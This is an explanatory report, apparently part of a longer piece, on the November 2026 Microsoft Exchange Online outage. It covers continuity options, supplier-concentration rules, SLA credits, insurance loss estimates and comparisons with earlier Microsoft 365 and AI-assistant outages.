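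Telephones are an imperfect backup, because some companies run their phone lines through Teams and many people keep their contacts' numbers in Outlook. Keeping a list of important numbers somewhere else takes little effort. Some people also used Bluetooth, which can send files between nearby devices without a server.

IT suppliers described more specialised measures to Millward. Corey Kirkendoll, whose company 5K Technical Services manages other firms' computers, called and texted customers and used an email-continuity service from the software company OpenText. David Stinner of US itek used software that put pop-up notices on customers' screens and let them report faults. He said it "eliminated hundreds of phone calls into our help desk".

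A small program on each computer connects to the supplier's own server and displays pop-up notices. Someone has to install the program beforehand, and the notices reach only computers that are online. They work better for short instructions, such as which telephone number to use, than for correspondence.

### How an email-continuity service works

A continuity service gives staff a temporary mailbox outside Exchange Online. The usual arrangement has four steps:

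1. **Routing.** A public entry called an MX record tells other mail servers where to deliver an organisation's email. The organisation points it at the continuity service, either permanently or when an outage begins.
2. **Storage.** On a normal day, a permanently connected service passes each message on to Exchange Online. If Exchange Online does not accept the message, the service keeps it.
3. **Temporary use.** Staff sign in to a separate website, read the stored mail and reply from their usual addresses.
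4. **Return.** When Exchange Online recovers, the service delivers the stored messages and copies of the replies to the normal mailboxes.

A permanent connection starts working at once. A change made during an outage takes longer, because other mail servers keep using the old record for a set time, often an hour. If an administrator had changed the record at 18:30 UTC on Thursday, soon after Microsoft's first notice about Exchange Online, almost all senders would have used the new route by 19:30, more than 20 hours before the outage officially ended. The organisation must also have authorised the service to send mail in its name, or recipients' spam filters may treat the replies as forgeries.

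The service has old messages only if it was copying them before the outage, and it may miss mail between colleagues, which Exchange Online normally delivers internally. Messages already waiting in Microsoft's queues stay there. Calendars, shared mailboxes and Teams chats need separate arrangements. Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude would not have access to the stored mail either, because they connect to the usual mailbox.

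A firm's continuity service cannot restore email for the people it writes to. If 60 of a firm's 100 outside contacts use Exchange Online and have no continuity service, the firm can exchange email normally with only the other 40 and still has to telephone the rest.

### Fake outage notices

An outage gives criminals a convincing pretext for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other secrets). Ubergizmo's *Outlook, Teams, And Copilot Are Down* (2026) reports that security experts urged IT teams to be very careful with delayed messages. This was general advice based on earlier outages, not a report of a successful phishing campaign.

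Criminals might send an employee a fake notice that Microsoft is holding ten undelivered messages, with a link to sign in and release them. The link opens a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page, where the criminals collect the password. Such a notice was more believable than usual on 13 and 14 November because Microsoft was still delivering delayed mail. Defender was also removing malicious messages late, which added to the risk.

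Ordinary users had nothing to install or release, so any message asking them to do so was suspicious. Administrators can check a claim by opening Microsoft's service pages directly instead of following a link. Organisations that plan to use text messages or pop-ups in an emergency should show staff in advance what a genuine one looks like, because criminals can imitate these messages too.

### The case for one supplier

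In a report that Millward quotes, the investment firm William Blair describes a choice between the simplicity of a single supplier and the greater resilience of several, which costs more. A single supplier also means less administration. An organisation has one account to close when an employee leaves, one set of rules for keeping records and one system checking for malicious mail, and a second mail system would duplicate all of these. The second system also sits idle most of the time, so nobody may notice that its list of users is out of date until they need the system.

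Whether a backup mailbox is worth its price depends on how often email fails and how much a lost day costs. As an invented example, suppose the backup costs £3 a month, or £36 a year, and saves half of the £100 in lost time that a day without email costs an office worker's employer. If such an outage happens once in ten years, the employer spends £360 to save £50. If it happens every year, the employer spends £36 a year to save £50. But if the employee schedules operations, and a lost day wastes £2,000 of operating-theatre time, the backup saves £1,000 per outage and is worth having even if there is only one a decade.

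This suggests buying backups for particular jobs instead of for everyone. Monzo, a British bank, has taken a similar approach with its own systems by building a completely separate backup bank (Neely, 2026, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*). The backup covers essentials such as card payments and balances, but not every feature of the app.

### The case for a second supplier

Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that companies need multiple providers for important services such as communication and data storage, and should test their backups. The November outage supports this advice, because buying more from Microsoft would not have given customers a way around the shared gateway. Keeping data in another region did not help either. Microsoft admitted in its final report that its "regional failure zones are too large", according to Information Age's *Microsoft issues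 'Code Red' after huge global outage* (2026).

People who favour using a single supplier can point out that other suppliers fail too. On 20 October, 23 days before the Microsoft outage, a power problem at a Google Cloud site in London disrupted British banks, courts and websites. Some of Kirkendoll's customers asked about moving to Google, but simply switching would replace one dependency with another. An organisation can use one service when the other fails only if it has both ready.

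The table shows how the benefit also varies by function, assuming the organisation had set up the second service and trained its staff before the outage.

| Function | What a second supplier could have kept running | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New email | Sending and receiving | Contacts on Exchange Online would read it late |
| Older email | Reading and searching a separate copy | The copy ends when the outage begins |
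| Calendar | Viewing appointments copied beforehand | Someone must merge any changes afterwards |
| Calls and meetings | Almost everything | Little extra benefit, since Teams worked for most people |
| Files | Opening and editing a second copy | Staff may end up with two versions of a document |
| AI assistants' mail functions | Searching and summarising the copied mail | Each assistant needs a connector to the second mailbox |

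The largest gains are in email and calendars. These gains would have helped the London bankers, for whom Teams could not replace exchanging documents with clients.

### Local systems and European alternatives

Bob Venero, head of the IT supplier Future Tech Enterprise, told Millward that his company was looking at email systems that run on an organisation's own premises. He would prefer Microsoft to offer Microsoft 365 or Outlook in that form. Microsoft already sells Exchange Server, which organisations run themselves, and a mailbox on it does not depend on the gateway that failed.

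The main objection to running Exchange Server in-house is security. In 2021, attackers used flaws in it to break into tens of thousands of organisations, many of which had been slow to install the patches. Exchange Online did not have those flaws. A hospital with a small IT team that runs its own server could therefore be less exposed to rare worldwide outages but easier to hack.

Calls for European or national alternatives reflect concerns about both outages and political control. For Breese, the outage exposed Britain's reliance on American companies. Information Age reports calls for Australia to reassess its digital sovereignty after disruption at agencies including its federal police and domestic intelligence service. A local supplier could reduce a foreign government's influence over public services, which is a reason to choose one even if its service is no more reliable. But the November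 outage is weak evidence for that argument, because it was caused by a software defect rather than a US government order.

The best reliability argument for using alternative suppliers is that a whole country is less likely to lose service at once. Suppose 20 hospitals use one supplier, which fails for a day once in ten years. All 20 lose email on the same day. If half of them use a second supplier with the same record, each supplier's outage affects only ten hospitals. The total is still 20 hospital-days without email, but during each outage the other ten hospitals are working normally and can take urgent patients from those affected.

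Some public bodies already rely less on Microsoft than others. Northern Ireland's health service does not rely primarily on the company, according to Lowden and Pye, while those of England, Scotland and Wales have contracts with it. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs in 2025. England's NHS is becoming more dependent on Microsoft, having agreed this year to give Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff. Moving a system of that size would take years and risk lost mail and missed appointments, so a backup for urgent communication is the quicker remedy.

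### Britain's rules on critical suppliers

Microsoft came under direct oversight by British financial regulators four months before the outage. The government had named it, Google, Amazon and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", with effect from 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly.

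Under the regulators' rules, a critical supplier must manage the risks to its most important services for finance, test how it would cope with a severe disruption, assess itself every year and promptly report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms. The regulators can demand information, order changes and, as a last resort, restrict the supplier's business with financial firms.

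The strictest duties apply only to services whose failure could threaten the financial system. Whether email qualifies is debatable, because most core systems ran without it in November but settlement staff needed it to check trades.

Banks cannot pass their responsibility to Microsoft. They must still vet suppliers and plan for failures, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Neely made the same point about the October outage, after which the payments company Revolut had to answer to its customers for a failure at Google. He thought the regulators' response would show what their new powers were for, and in particular whether they would ask how one fault had reached so many banks. The same question applied to the Microsoft outage, which happened less than a month later.

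On 17 November, four days after the outage ended, the Treasury added five more companies to the list, bringing it to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The outage probably didn't prompt the decision, because the Treasury has to notify a company and consider its objections before adding it. One of the five was Bloomberg, whose chat service London traders relied on when Outlook failed.

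### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how to continue when a supplier fails. They must report a major incident to their supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A bank could therefore have had to report the November outage before Microsoft had explained it.

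DORA also requires firms to consider the risk of depending too heavily on one supplier. It allows them to use several but does not require it. For critical functions, they need an exit plan for leaving a supplier. Such a plan is little help in a 24-hour outage, because moving thousands of mailboxes takes weeks or months. Instead, the separate duty to plan for continuity would lead a bank to approve a backup channel in advance.

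European supervisors named Microsoft as one of 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. They can inspect it and recommend changes. If Microsoft refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The supervisors cannot directly force Microsoft to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

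Both sets of rules protect the financial system but do not cover hospitals, courts or police forces, where the outage had its most serious documented effects.

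## Who bore the cost: service credits and insurance

Customers probably bore most of the cost of the outage. Under Microsoft's service agreement, an organisation cut off for the whole outage can claim a service credit, which takes half of one month's Exchange Online fee off its bill. Most published estimates of insurers' losses are below $1 billion, while one estimate of the total damage exceeds $7 billion.

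### How the agreement measures availability

Microsoft promises that Exchange Online will be available at least 99.9% of the time each month. It calculates availability separately for each customer, with a formula that appears in Microsoft's *Explain service level agreement (SLAs) concepts*:

availability = (user minutes − downtime) ÷ user minutes × 100

User minutes are the number of users multiplied by the minutes in the month. Downtime is the length of each failure multiplied by the number of users it affected. November has 43,200 minutes, so an organisation with 1,000 users has 43.2 million user minutes. If 300 of those users lost email for the official 23 hours 50 minutes, downtime would be 429,000 user minutes and availability would be 99.01%.

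For Exchange Online, downtime means time when users cannot send or receive email through Outlook on the web. A fault confined to the desktop program or a phone app does not count. The credit rises in three steps:

| Monthly availability | Credit | Downtime needed in November, if all users are affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 99.9% | 25% | More than 43 minutes |
| Below 99% | 50% | More than 7 hours 12 minutes |
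| Below 95% | 100% | More than 36 hours |

These are Microsoft's long-standing terms for Exchange Online, but the company often revises the agreement. Its download page, *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services*, already has a December 2026 edition. The edition in force during an incident determines the credit, according to *Claiming SLA Credit for Microsoft Service Outages*, a licensing partner's guide, so customers need the terms that applied in November.

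### Availability in November

A customer whose users were all cut off would get the same 50% credit under any reasonable way of counting the outage. The table assumes no other downtime that month.

| End of downtime | Length | Availability | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email returned to Redmond's organisation, around 10:00 UTC on Friday | 17 h 40 min | 97.55% | 50% |
| Webmail returned worldwide, 14:17 on Friday | 21 h 57 min | 96.95% | 50% |
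| Official end of the impact, 16:10 on Friday | 23 h 50 min | 96.69% | 50% |
| Formal closure, 04:15 on Saturday | 35 h 55 min | 95.01% | 50% |

The return of webmail best fits the end of downtime as the agreement defines it. Even if downtime lasted until the incident's formal closure, it would be five minutes too short for the customer to receive a full credit.

The share of users affected matters more. If fewer than about 30% of users lost email for the official duration, availability stays above 99% and the credit falls to 25%. If fewer than about 3% did, there is no credit, even though each of them lost just as much time.

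Worldwide average availability does not determine service credits. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low*, published by the site Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, reported availability of 99.526% for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the site began keeping records in 2013, and explained that this figure did not oblige Microsoft to pay. For a customer cut off throughout the November outage, availability for the October to December quarter can be at most 98.92%.

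### Exclusions, Copilot and outside connectors

The agreement excludes, among other things, failures of a customer's equipment or internet connection, events outside Microsoft's reasonable control, and trial versions. None of these exclusions obviously applies to a defect in Microsoft's gateway servers.

Microsoft 365 Copilot does not appear to have its own availability promise. A January 2026 copy of the agreement lists Exchange Online separately among the Office services, but apparently not Copilot. Microsoft may have added an entry since. Without one, a customer who pays extra for Copilot can claim for an unavailable mailbox, but not for Copilot being unable to read it.

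Users of ChatGPT and Claude have no claim against Microsoft for a failed connector, because Microsoft excludes "separately branded services made available with or connected to" its own. Those who pay for Exchange Online and lost access to it can still claim for that service. Any compensation for the connector would have to come from OpenAI or Anthropic under their own contracts.

### What a credit is worth

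Suppose a firm with 100 employees pays $5 a month for each mailbox, or $500 in total. Its 50% credit is $250. If each employee lost one hour of useful work, at a cost to the firm of $40 an hour, the outage cost $4,000, and the credit covers about 6% of that. A full credit would cover only an eighth. (All these amounts are invented.)

Most large organisations buy email as part of a bundle. For these licences, Microsoft applies only a percentage of the credit, depending on which services failed, according to *Claiming SLA Credit for Microsoft Service Outages*. If the same firm paid $3,000 for a bundle, at $30 a user, and Exchange Online accounted for a fifth of the price, the credit would be half of that $600 share, or $300.

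Credits depend on the price of the service, not the value of the work that relies on it. A hospital that cancelled an operation and an office that postponed a newsletter would receive the same credit per mailbox if they paid the same price.

### How customers claim

Microsoft does not usually grant credits automatically to every customer in an outage. TD Synnex, a distributor that supplies Microsoft licences to smaller resellers, made this point in an email that Millward described on 13 November. The distributor sent resellers a form to complete for each affected customer and asked for any evidence they had of the disruption. It promised to coordinate the claims and track their progress, but Microsoft decides who qualifies and how much they receive.

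Microsoft accepts claims for service credits from distributors and from partners that deal with it directly, but not from resellers that buy through a distributor. A small business that buys from one of these resellers has to send its evidence to the reseller, which passes it to the distributor to file the claim.

Useful evidence for a claim includes Microsoft's incident number, EX1550543, the number of affected users, the times they lost and regained webmail, and records of calls to the help desk. Under the agreement's usual terms, Microsoft must receive the claim by the end of the month after the incident, which is 31 December for this outage. *Claiming SLA Credit for Microsoft Service Outages* advises waiting until Microsoft has invoiced the month, because the month's total downtime isn't known until then. Customers who wait have a few weeks to claim, or less if their distributor sets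 an earlier deadline.

There is no clear evidence that Microsoft has since decided to grant credits without a claim, so customers who assume it will could miss the deadline to file one.

### The $100 million to $700 million range

On 17 November, Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) compiled estimates from several firms. The $100 million estimate came from CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, and the $700 million estimate from the insurance broker Acrisure. However, Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, credits the $700 million to the risk modeller Kovrr, so Acrisure may have been passing on Kovrr's figure.

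| Firm | Estimate of insured losses |
|---|---|
| CyberCube | Most likely below $100 million; upper limit $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency | $300 million to $500 million |
| Acrisure | $700 million |
| Kovrr | $700 million, within a range of $300 million to $1.4 billion |
| Euler ILS, an investment firm | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker | No figure; minimal effect expected |

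The headline range's minimum of $100 million is too high, because CyberCube's most likely figure is below that.

CyberCube explained its method most fully. According to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, it ran a database of the industry's policies through a catastrophe model, which simulates the effect of one event on many insured companies. It then took into account how easily companies had switched to other ways of communicating, the absence of reported data loss, and the small number of reports of lost revenue. It expects the outage to cost insurers 0% to 2% of worldwide cyber insurance premiums.

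The firms made these estimates before Microsoft's final report. Nir Perry, chief executive of the risk analytics firm Cyberwrite, told Hinton that the high and low estimates differed mainly in the share of customers assumed to have been affected by the outage.

Even the higher figures would be manageable for the industry. Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass extreme losses to investors. Willard (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* that Euler ILS expects losses well below the level at which cyber catastrophe bonds would pay out.

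### Why insurers pay only part of the loss

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when it cannot operate normally. Many cyber policies pay only after an actual or suspected break-in, according to *Microsoft outage misses the trigger in most cyber policies* (Wood, 2026). To cover this outage, a policy has to include accidental failures as well as attacks, and it has to extend to failures at outside technology suppliers. If it lists those suppliers by name, Microsoft has to be among them.

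Hinton reports that Microsoft saw fake outage notices within a day of the outage. A company tricked by one may have a stronger claim under an insurance policy that requires a security breach.

Policies also have a waiting period, commonly 8 or 12 hours, before cover begins. The outage lasted longer than either, but how many of the remaining hours fell during office hours depends on the time zone. The table is for an office open from nine to five with a policy that pays only for time after the waiting period.

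| Office | Working time lost | Covered after 8 hours | Covered after 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New York | 7 h 50 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 10 min |
| London | 7 h 50 min | 7 h 10 min | 7 h 10 min |
| Tokyo | 8 h | 7 h 40 min | 3 h 40 min |

In New York, most of the lost working time fell within the waiting period, and cover began after the office had closed. In London, the waiting period passed mostly overnight, so almost all of Friday could count towards a claim.

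The company then has to prove that it lost income. Suppose a wholesaler misses orders worth $30,000 in profit during the outage, but customers place $20,000 worth of them again the following week. Its lost profit is $10,000. If 30% of that fell within the waiting period, $7,000 remains. After a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays $2,000. If staff also wasted $15,000 of paid time without losing further sales, the wholesaler's total loss is $25,000, of which the insurer covers $2,000.

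Many businesses would have even less to claim, because a late email often delays a sale without losing it. Perry makes an exception for businesses that receive urgent transactions by email, such as freight brokers taking same-day bookings, wholesalers receiving orders, and professional firms with filing deadlines. One insurance broker said it had received notices of claims by 13 November.

Cyberwrite also modelled a deliberately extreme case in which email is essential to every business. From a random sample of 50,000 companies, it took the 25,059 that used Exchange Online and assumed that each lost all its income for 24 hours. The modelled loss was $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion, of which insurers would pay about a tenth, or $740 million to $850 million. These figures are not an estimate of the actual losses in November. Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion make up 4% of the group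 but account for more than 70% of the modelled loss.

### Disputes and lawsuits

In *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies*, Daly (2026) expected complex disputes between insurers and the forensic accountants who calculate lost income. In the wholesaler's claim, for example, they might argue about which orders it would have received anyway and which customers came back.

It is unclear whether any customer has sued Microsoft over the outage. The first obstacle to a lawsuit would be the service agreement, which makes credits the customer's only remedy for poor availability. An insurer that pays a claim can sometimes take over the customer's right to sue the supplier, but it generally has to accept the same contractual limits.

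### Estimates of the total loss

Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, put the worldwide damage at more than $7 billion. Life.ru's *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (2026), a Russian news story, took the figure from the German newspaper Bild the day after the outage officially ended and did not explain the calculation. The total is plausible on a rough check, since it comes to about $15.60 for each of Microsoft's 450 million paid seats, or 23 minutes of work at $40 an hour. But people made up some of the delayed work later, and a few minutes lost by an operating team cost far more than average.

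The same story said Microsoft could face demands to refund about $830 million in subscription fees for the day. That is about $1.84 a seat, or $55 a month, which seems high for an average that includes many cheaper licences. The $830 million total is also a poor guide to what Microsoft owes, because the agreement sets credits as a percentage of the monthly fee and does not refund lost days.

CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) gives a figure of more than $6 billion. It covers only the United States but includes other recent outages, so the Microsoft outage's share would be smaller.

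On 2 December, *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) put Microsoft's own cost at nearly $500 million. It reported that the company's top commercial executive had given a figure and that an outside estimate was far higher. Kommersant's *Сбой в работе почтового сервиса Outlook может обойтись Microsoft в $500 млн* (2026) added that management expected the outage to slow cloud revenue growth by 1–2%.

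$500 million is about $1.11 per paid seat, less than half the $2.50 credit in the invented example. That would be consistent with many customers receiving a smaller credit or none, but the $500 million may also include lost sales. Ehsan thinks the larger cost could come later, when customers decide whether to renew their contracts.

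## Earlier outages of Microsoft 365 and AI services

Microsoft 365 had at least three other large outages in the 13 months before November 2026. A configuration error triggered one in October 2025, a shortage of server capacity triggered another in January 2026, and an authentication fault triggered a third that began on 31 August 2026. Each spread through components that many services share. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within an hour and a half of one another on 3 September, as Microsoft was finishing its repairs from the August outage, but no evidence connects those failures to Microsoft. Large outages are too rare, and the published statistics too limited, to establish whether such outages are becoming more frequent.

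### October 2025: a bad configuration in Azure Front Door

Azure Front Door is a network of Microsoft servers at more than 210 sites. It receives traffic for customers' websites and many of Microsoft's own services. When a customer changes a setting, Front Door copies the change to every site, which at the time took five to ten minutes. On 29 October 2025, incompatible settings spread this way and crashed servers around the world.

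Microsoft had safeguards against this. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, an account by three of the company's managers, explain how the settings passed them:

1. Two versions of Microsoft's control software processed a series of changes and produced data that the traffic servers could not handle safely.
2. Microsoft's systems sent out the data in stages and checked the servers' health at each stage. The servers passed because the step that would crash them ran later.
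3. The systems then saved the new settings as the "last known good" copy, which they use to undo a bad change.
4. The servers began clearing old settings from memory. A latent defect in this clean-up crashed the process that controls each server.

By then the emergency copy also contained the bad settings. A second defect also slowed recovery, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later article in the same series. Servers could normally recover from such a crash in about an hour by reusing locally stored settings, but the defect discarded them. The servers therefore had to reprocess the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft also restored traffic gradually to avoid overloading the servers, according to a statement relayed in Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025).

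Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), the notice to Microsoft 365 customers, puts the disruption at 8 hours 20 minutes, from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 the next day. InfoQ (2025) reports that the wider failure lasted nearly nine hours and also affected Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. Within Microsoft 365, the main problems were in administration sites and in Defender, Intune, Purview and Power Apps. Some Teams users could not get transcripts or use Copilot in meetings, and Teams had trouble providing location data for emergency calls. The notice lists problems with Outlook add-ins and network connections, but no general mailbox outage.

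Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. Servers now finish processing new settings before the rollout continues, so a crash shows up within seconds. Each server also has an isolated process, the "Food Taster", that tests new settings first and carries no customer traffic. Microsoft scheduled two larger repairs for 2026, to allow recovery within ten minutes by April and to divide Front Door into small, separate cells by June.

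### January 2026: too little capacity in North America

The outage of 22 January 2026 was more like November's. Microsoft attributed it to high load on part of its North American infrastructure, where maintenance had reduced capacity. The outage lasted from 18:55 UTC to 04:45 the next day. People in Europe, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region could lose service if their traffic went through the affected servers, but Microsoft did not report server failures in those regions.

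According to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026), Microsoft announced at 21:14 UTC, 2 hours 19 minutes after the outage began, that the affected machines were working again. The disruption continued for another seven and a half hours because traffic was unevenly distributed, and one change Microsoft made to speed up the recovery created further imbalances. David Stinner, the IT supplier who used pop-up notices in November, thought a backup system had been too small to carry the load during maintenance. That fits Microsoft's explanation, but Stinner was judging from outside the company.

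Users had trouble sending and receiving email, searching files, creating Teams chats and meetings, and opening the Defender and Purview sites. Microsoft also listed To Do and Universal Print as affected, as it did in November. It did not list Microsoft 365 Copilot. The only AI feature it named was Facilitator, a note-taking agent for Teams meetings, whose settings may not have worked. Copilot had failed in North America a week earlier, on 15 January, but Microsoft blamed that failure on a configuration change and fixed it within an hour of acknowledging it.

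Microsoft planned to review its load and thresholds and to look for ways to resolve future incidents faster, but these plans did not commit it to a particular repair.

### August 2026: an authentication fault that lasted three days

The third outage began on Monday 31 August 2026 in the systems that check whether a user or program may access a service. Microsoft blamed "a core authentication configuration" that several Microsoft 365 services use. The Stack reported that Microsoft later said a misconfiguration might have prevented authentication components from reaching part of its infrastructure. Engineers reinstalled the components and restarted the machines that needed them.

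Some coverage blamed an expired certificate, a digital credential that computers use to prove their identity. Messageware (2026), a security software company, reports that the theory came from an error message one administrator saw and that Microsoft never confirmed it. The theory is plausible, since an expired certificate caused a Teams outage in 2020, but a single error message could also be a side effect of another fault.

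The outage affected all ways of connecting to Exchange Online, as in November. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notices, also lists problems in Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive, Purview, Defender and Universal Print. Copilot requests that needed material such as email could fail, and so could tasks in Cowork, a Copilot feature for longer work. Microsoft Graph had trouble reaching Exchange Online data. The ChatGPT and Claude connectors read mail through Graph, so they were probably affected too.

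Published durations range from two days to more than three:

- **About 48 hours.** Messageware counts to 2 September, when by its own timeline Exchange Online, OneDrive, SharePoint and Universal Print had not fully recovered.
- **About 67 hours.** Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) gives a start of 14:56 UTC on 31 August and an end of 10:00 on 3 September.
- **About 75 hours.** Microsoft's notices give a start of 15:08 on 31 August, and the notice announcing that all impact had ended is from 18:24 on 3 September.

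The last figure is the best supported. At 10:25 on 3 September, after Suped's end time, Microsoft was still reporting that some people could not sign in to Outlook on the web or download attachments. At 16:24 it said the latest repair had not reached a small part of its infrastructure, where Outlook's mobile and Mac apps were also affected. OpenText's *Some users may be unable to connect to Microsoft 365 Exchange Online* (2026) relayed Microsoft's announcement at 18:33 that service was restored. The last users may have regained service up to two hours before that announcement, so the outage lasted between 73 and 75 hours.

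For most users it was much shorter. Mail delivery and search had largely recovered by 1 September, and on 3 September the remaining problems affected less than 1% of the infrastructure. If Microsoft's 450 million paid seats were spread evenly, 1% would be 4.5 million. The November outage lasted a third as long but kept most users out of their mailboxes for much longer. By Kehoe's count, Downdetector complaints also stayed high for longer in November than in any other large outage of the past year.

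The notices of 3 September contain no plans for preventing a repeat. Any such plans would be in the post-incident report, which Suped says Microsoft published later that month.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

While Microsoft was dealing with those last users, three AI assistants failed. The third was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, also known as xAI.

| Assistant | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | The company's explanation |
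|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | About 14:43 | 16:15 or 16:55 | A "routing error" |

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives most of the times, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the later end time for ChatGPT. These failures affected the assistants themselves. Anthropic reported errors in three of its models, so pasting an email into Claude would not have been a reliable workaround, whereas in November it mostly was.

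The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. They began seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. Anthropic is one of these companies. In May 2026 it agreed to use the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). However, Anthropic has not named the infrastructure that failed. If it was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran on other machines, and a single fault would have had to affect both sets of machines.

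The case for including ChatGPT is weaker. It failed about 80 minutes after Claude, and OpenAI gave its own explanation. Some users suggested that people had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it when the other two stopped working. A sudden rise in traffic can expose a routing fault, but OpenAI did not report one. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini that day, but Google's service history shows no matching incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

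Microsoft's outage appears to have overlapped with those of the three assistants by coincidence. Its authentication fault had begun almost three days earlier, and in notices before and after 13:23, Microsoft described the remaining trouble as limited to Outlook on the web. ITPro found no reported downtime at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Yet The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* described the assistants and Microsoft's email as recovering together from "a technical issue" in Exchange Online, which would lead a reader to conclude that one fault had stopped them all.

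### The outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | Shared component | Spread | Obstacle to recovery | Effect on AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Incompatible settings | Azure Front Door | Worldwide, through automatic copying | Servers had to rebuild their settings | Copilot failed for some users in Teams meetings |
| January 2026 | High load during maintenance | Part of the North American infrastructure | Users whose traffic went through it | Unevenly distributed traffic | Facilitator settings may have failed |
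| August 2026 | Authentication misconfiguration | Authentication for several services | Across Microsoft 365 | Repairs did not reach every machine | Copilot requests that needed mail could fail |
| 3 September 2026 | Memphis outage (Grok); routing error (ChatGPT); undisclosed (Claude) | None established | Three assistants; common cause unproven | Mostly undisclosed | The assistants themselves failed |
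| November 2026 | Three load conditions that activated a latent defect | Exchange Online gateway servers | Worldwide, from server to server | Restarted servers hung again | Copilot and outside connectors could not reliably read mail |

The November outage combined features of two earlier ones. Maintenance had reduced capacity before the load rose, as in January, and a latent defect had passed Microsoft's checks because it caused trouble only later, as in October 2025. The August outage resembles November's mainly in its effects, because in both cases software could not reach mailboxes.

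### Whether earlier repairs should have limited the November outage

The November outage came from a defect in Windows code on the Exchange Online gateway servers, so the repairs to Front Door could not have prevented it. Copying the "Food Taster" to those servers would not have helped much either. It carries no customer traffic, and the defect appeared only under heavy load, so the July fix would probably have passed its test.

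Two other ideas from the same programme could have reduced the damage if Microsoft had applied them to the gateway. Dividing the servers into small, separate cells would have stopped failed servers in one group from overloading the next. The other idea is recurring drills, in which the Front Door team has deliberately broken its own systems since late 2025. One drill in February 2026 simulated the complete loss of Front Door. A similar drill on the gateway, with realistic traffic and the newest machines, might have exposed the defect or at least shown engineers how a restarted server behaved.

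Microsoft understood the general danger by December 2025, when Tiwari and colleagues wrote that hidden bugs "can remain undetected until a specific combination of customer traffic patterns" or configuration changes sets them off. Eleven months later, an unusual combination of traffic and capacity set off such a bug on the email gateway. But Microsoft planned to take about eight months to divide Front Door alone into cells, so it is not clear that it could have rebuilt the gateway in the same year.

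Microsoft's promises after the January outage are more relevant, because they concerned Microsoft 365 and the same kind of overload. The promised review of load thresholds should have covered how much capacity engineers may remove for maintenance, and what happens if another service's traffic arrives during that work. A slightly larger margin might have prevented the collapse, but a review that relied on the existing load tests would have found the margin adequate. Microsoft also promised to resolve incidents faster. November's outage lasted more than twice as long as January's, although its cause was harder to find.

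Microsoft had two further warnings six weeks before the November outage, both described in its *Azure status history* (2026). On 29 September, a planned update in a Swedish region cleared stored data at the busiest time of day, and requests to one internal service rose to about 20 times their normal level. The service's machines ran out of network connections and failed an automatic health check that required them to reach a database. They then restarted, which left fewer machines to handle the load. Engineers added computing power, but the restarts continued until they changed the health check, more than five and a half hours after the trouble began. Customers who rent OpenAI's models through Azure had errors and delays throughout.

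The next day, paused updates resumed on many Azure network gateways at once. This overloaded the system that configures the gateways in more than 30 regions. Microsoft concluded that its load protection had been inadequate. It set a target of June 2027 for improving how that system refuses excess requests.

These were different systems from the Exchange Online gateway, and six weeks was too short to redesign it. But by the end of September, Microsoft had evidence from its own services that restarts can prolong an overload and that extra capacity may not end one. Engineers working on the gateway in November could have used both lessons, though it is unclear whether they had received the reviews.

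### Whether such failures are becoming more frequent

Four large Microsoft 365 outages in little more than a year could be a trend or a chance cluster. If such outages happened at random, twice a year on average, about one year in seven would still have four or more. A longer record would be needed to tell whether the service is getting worse or just had a bad year.

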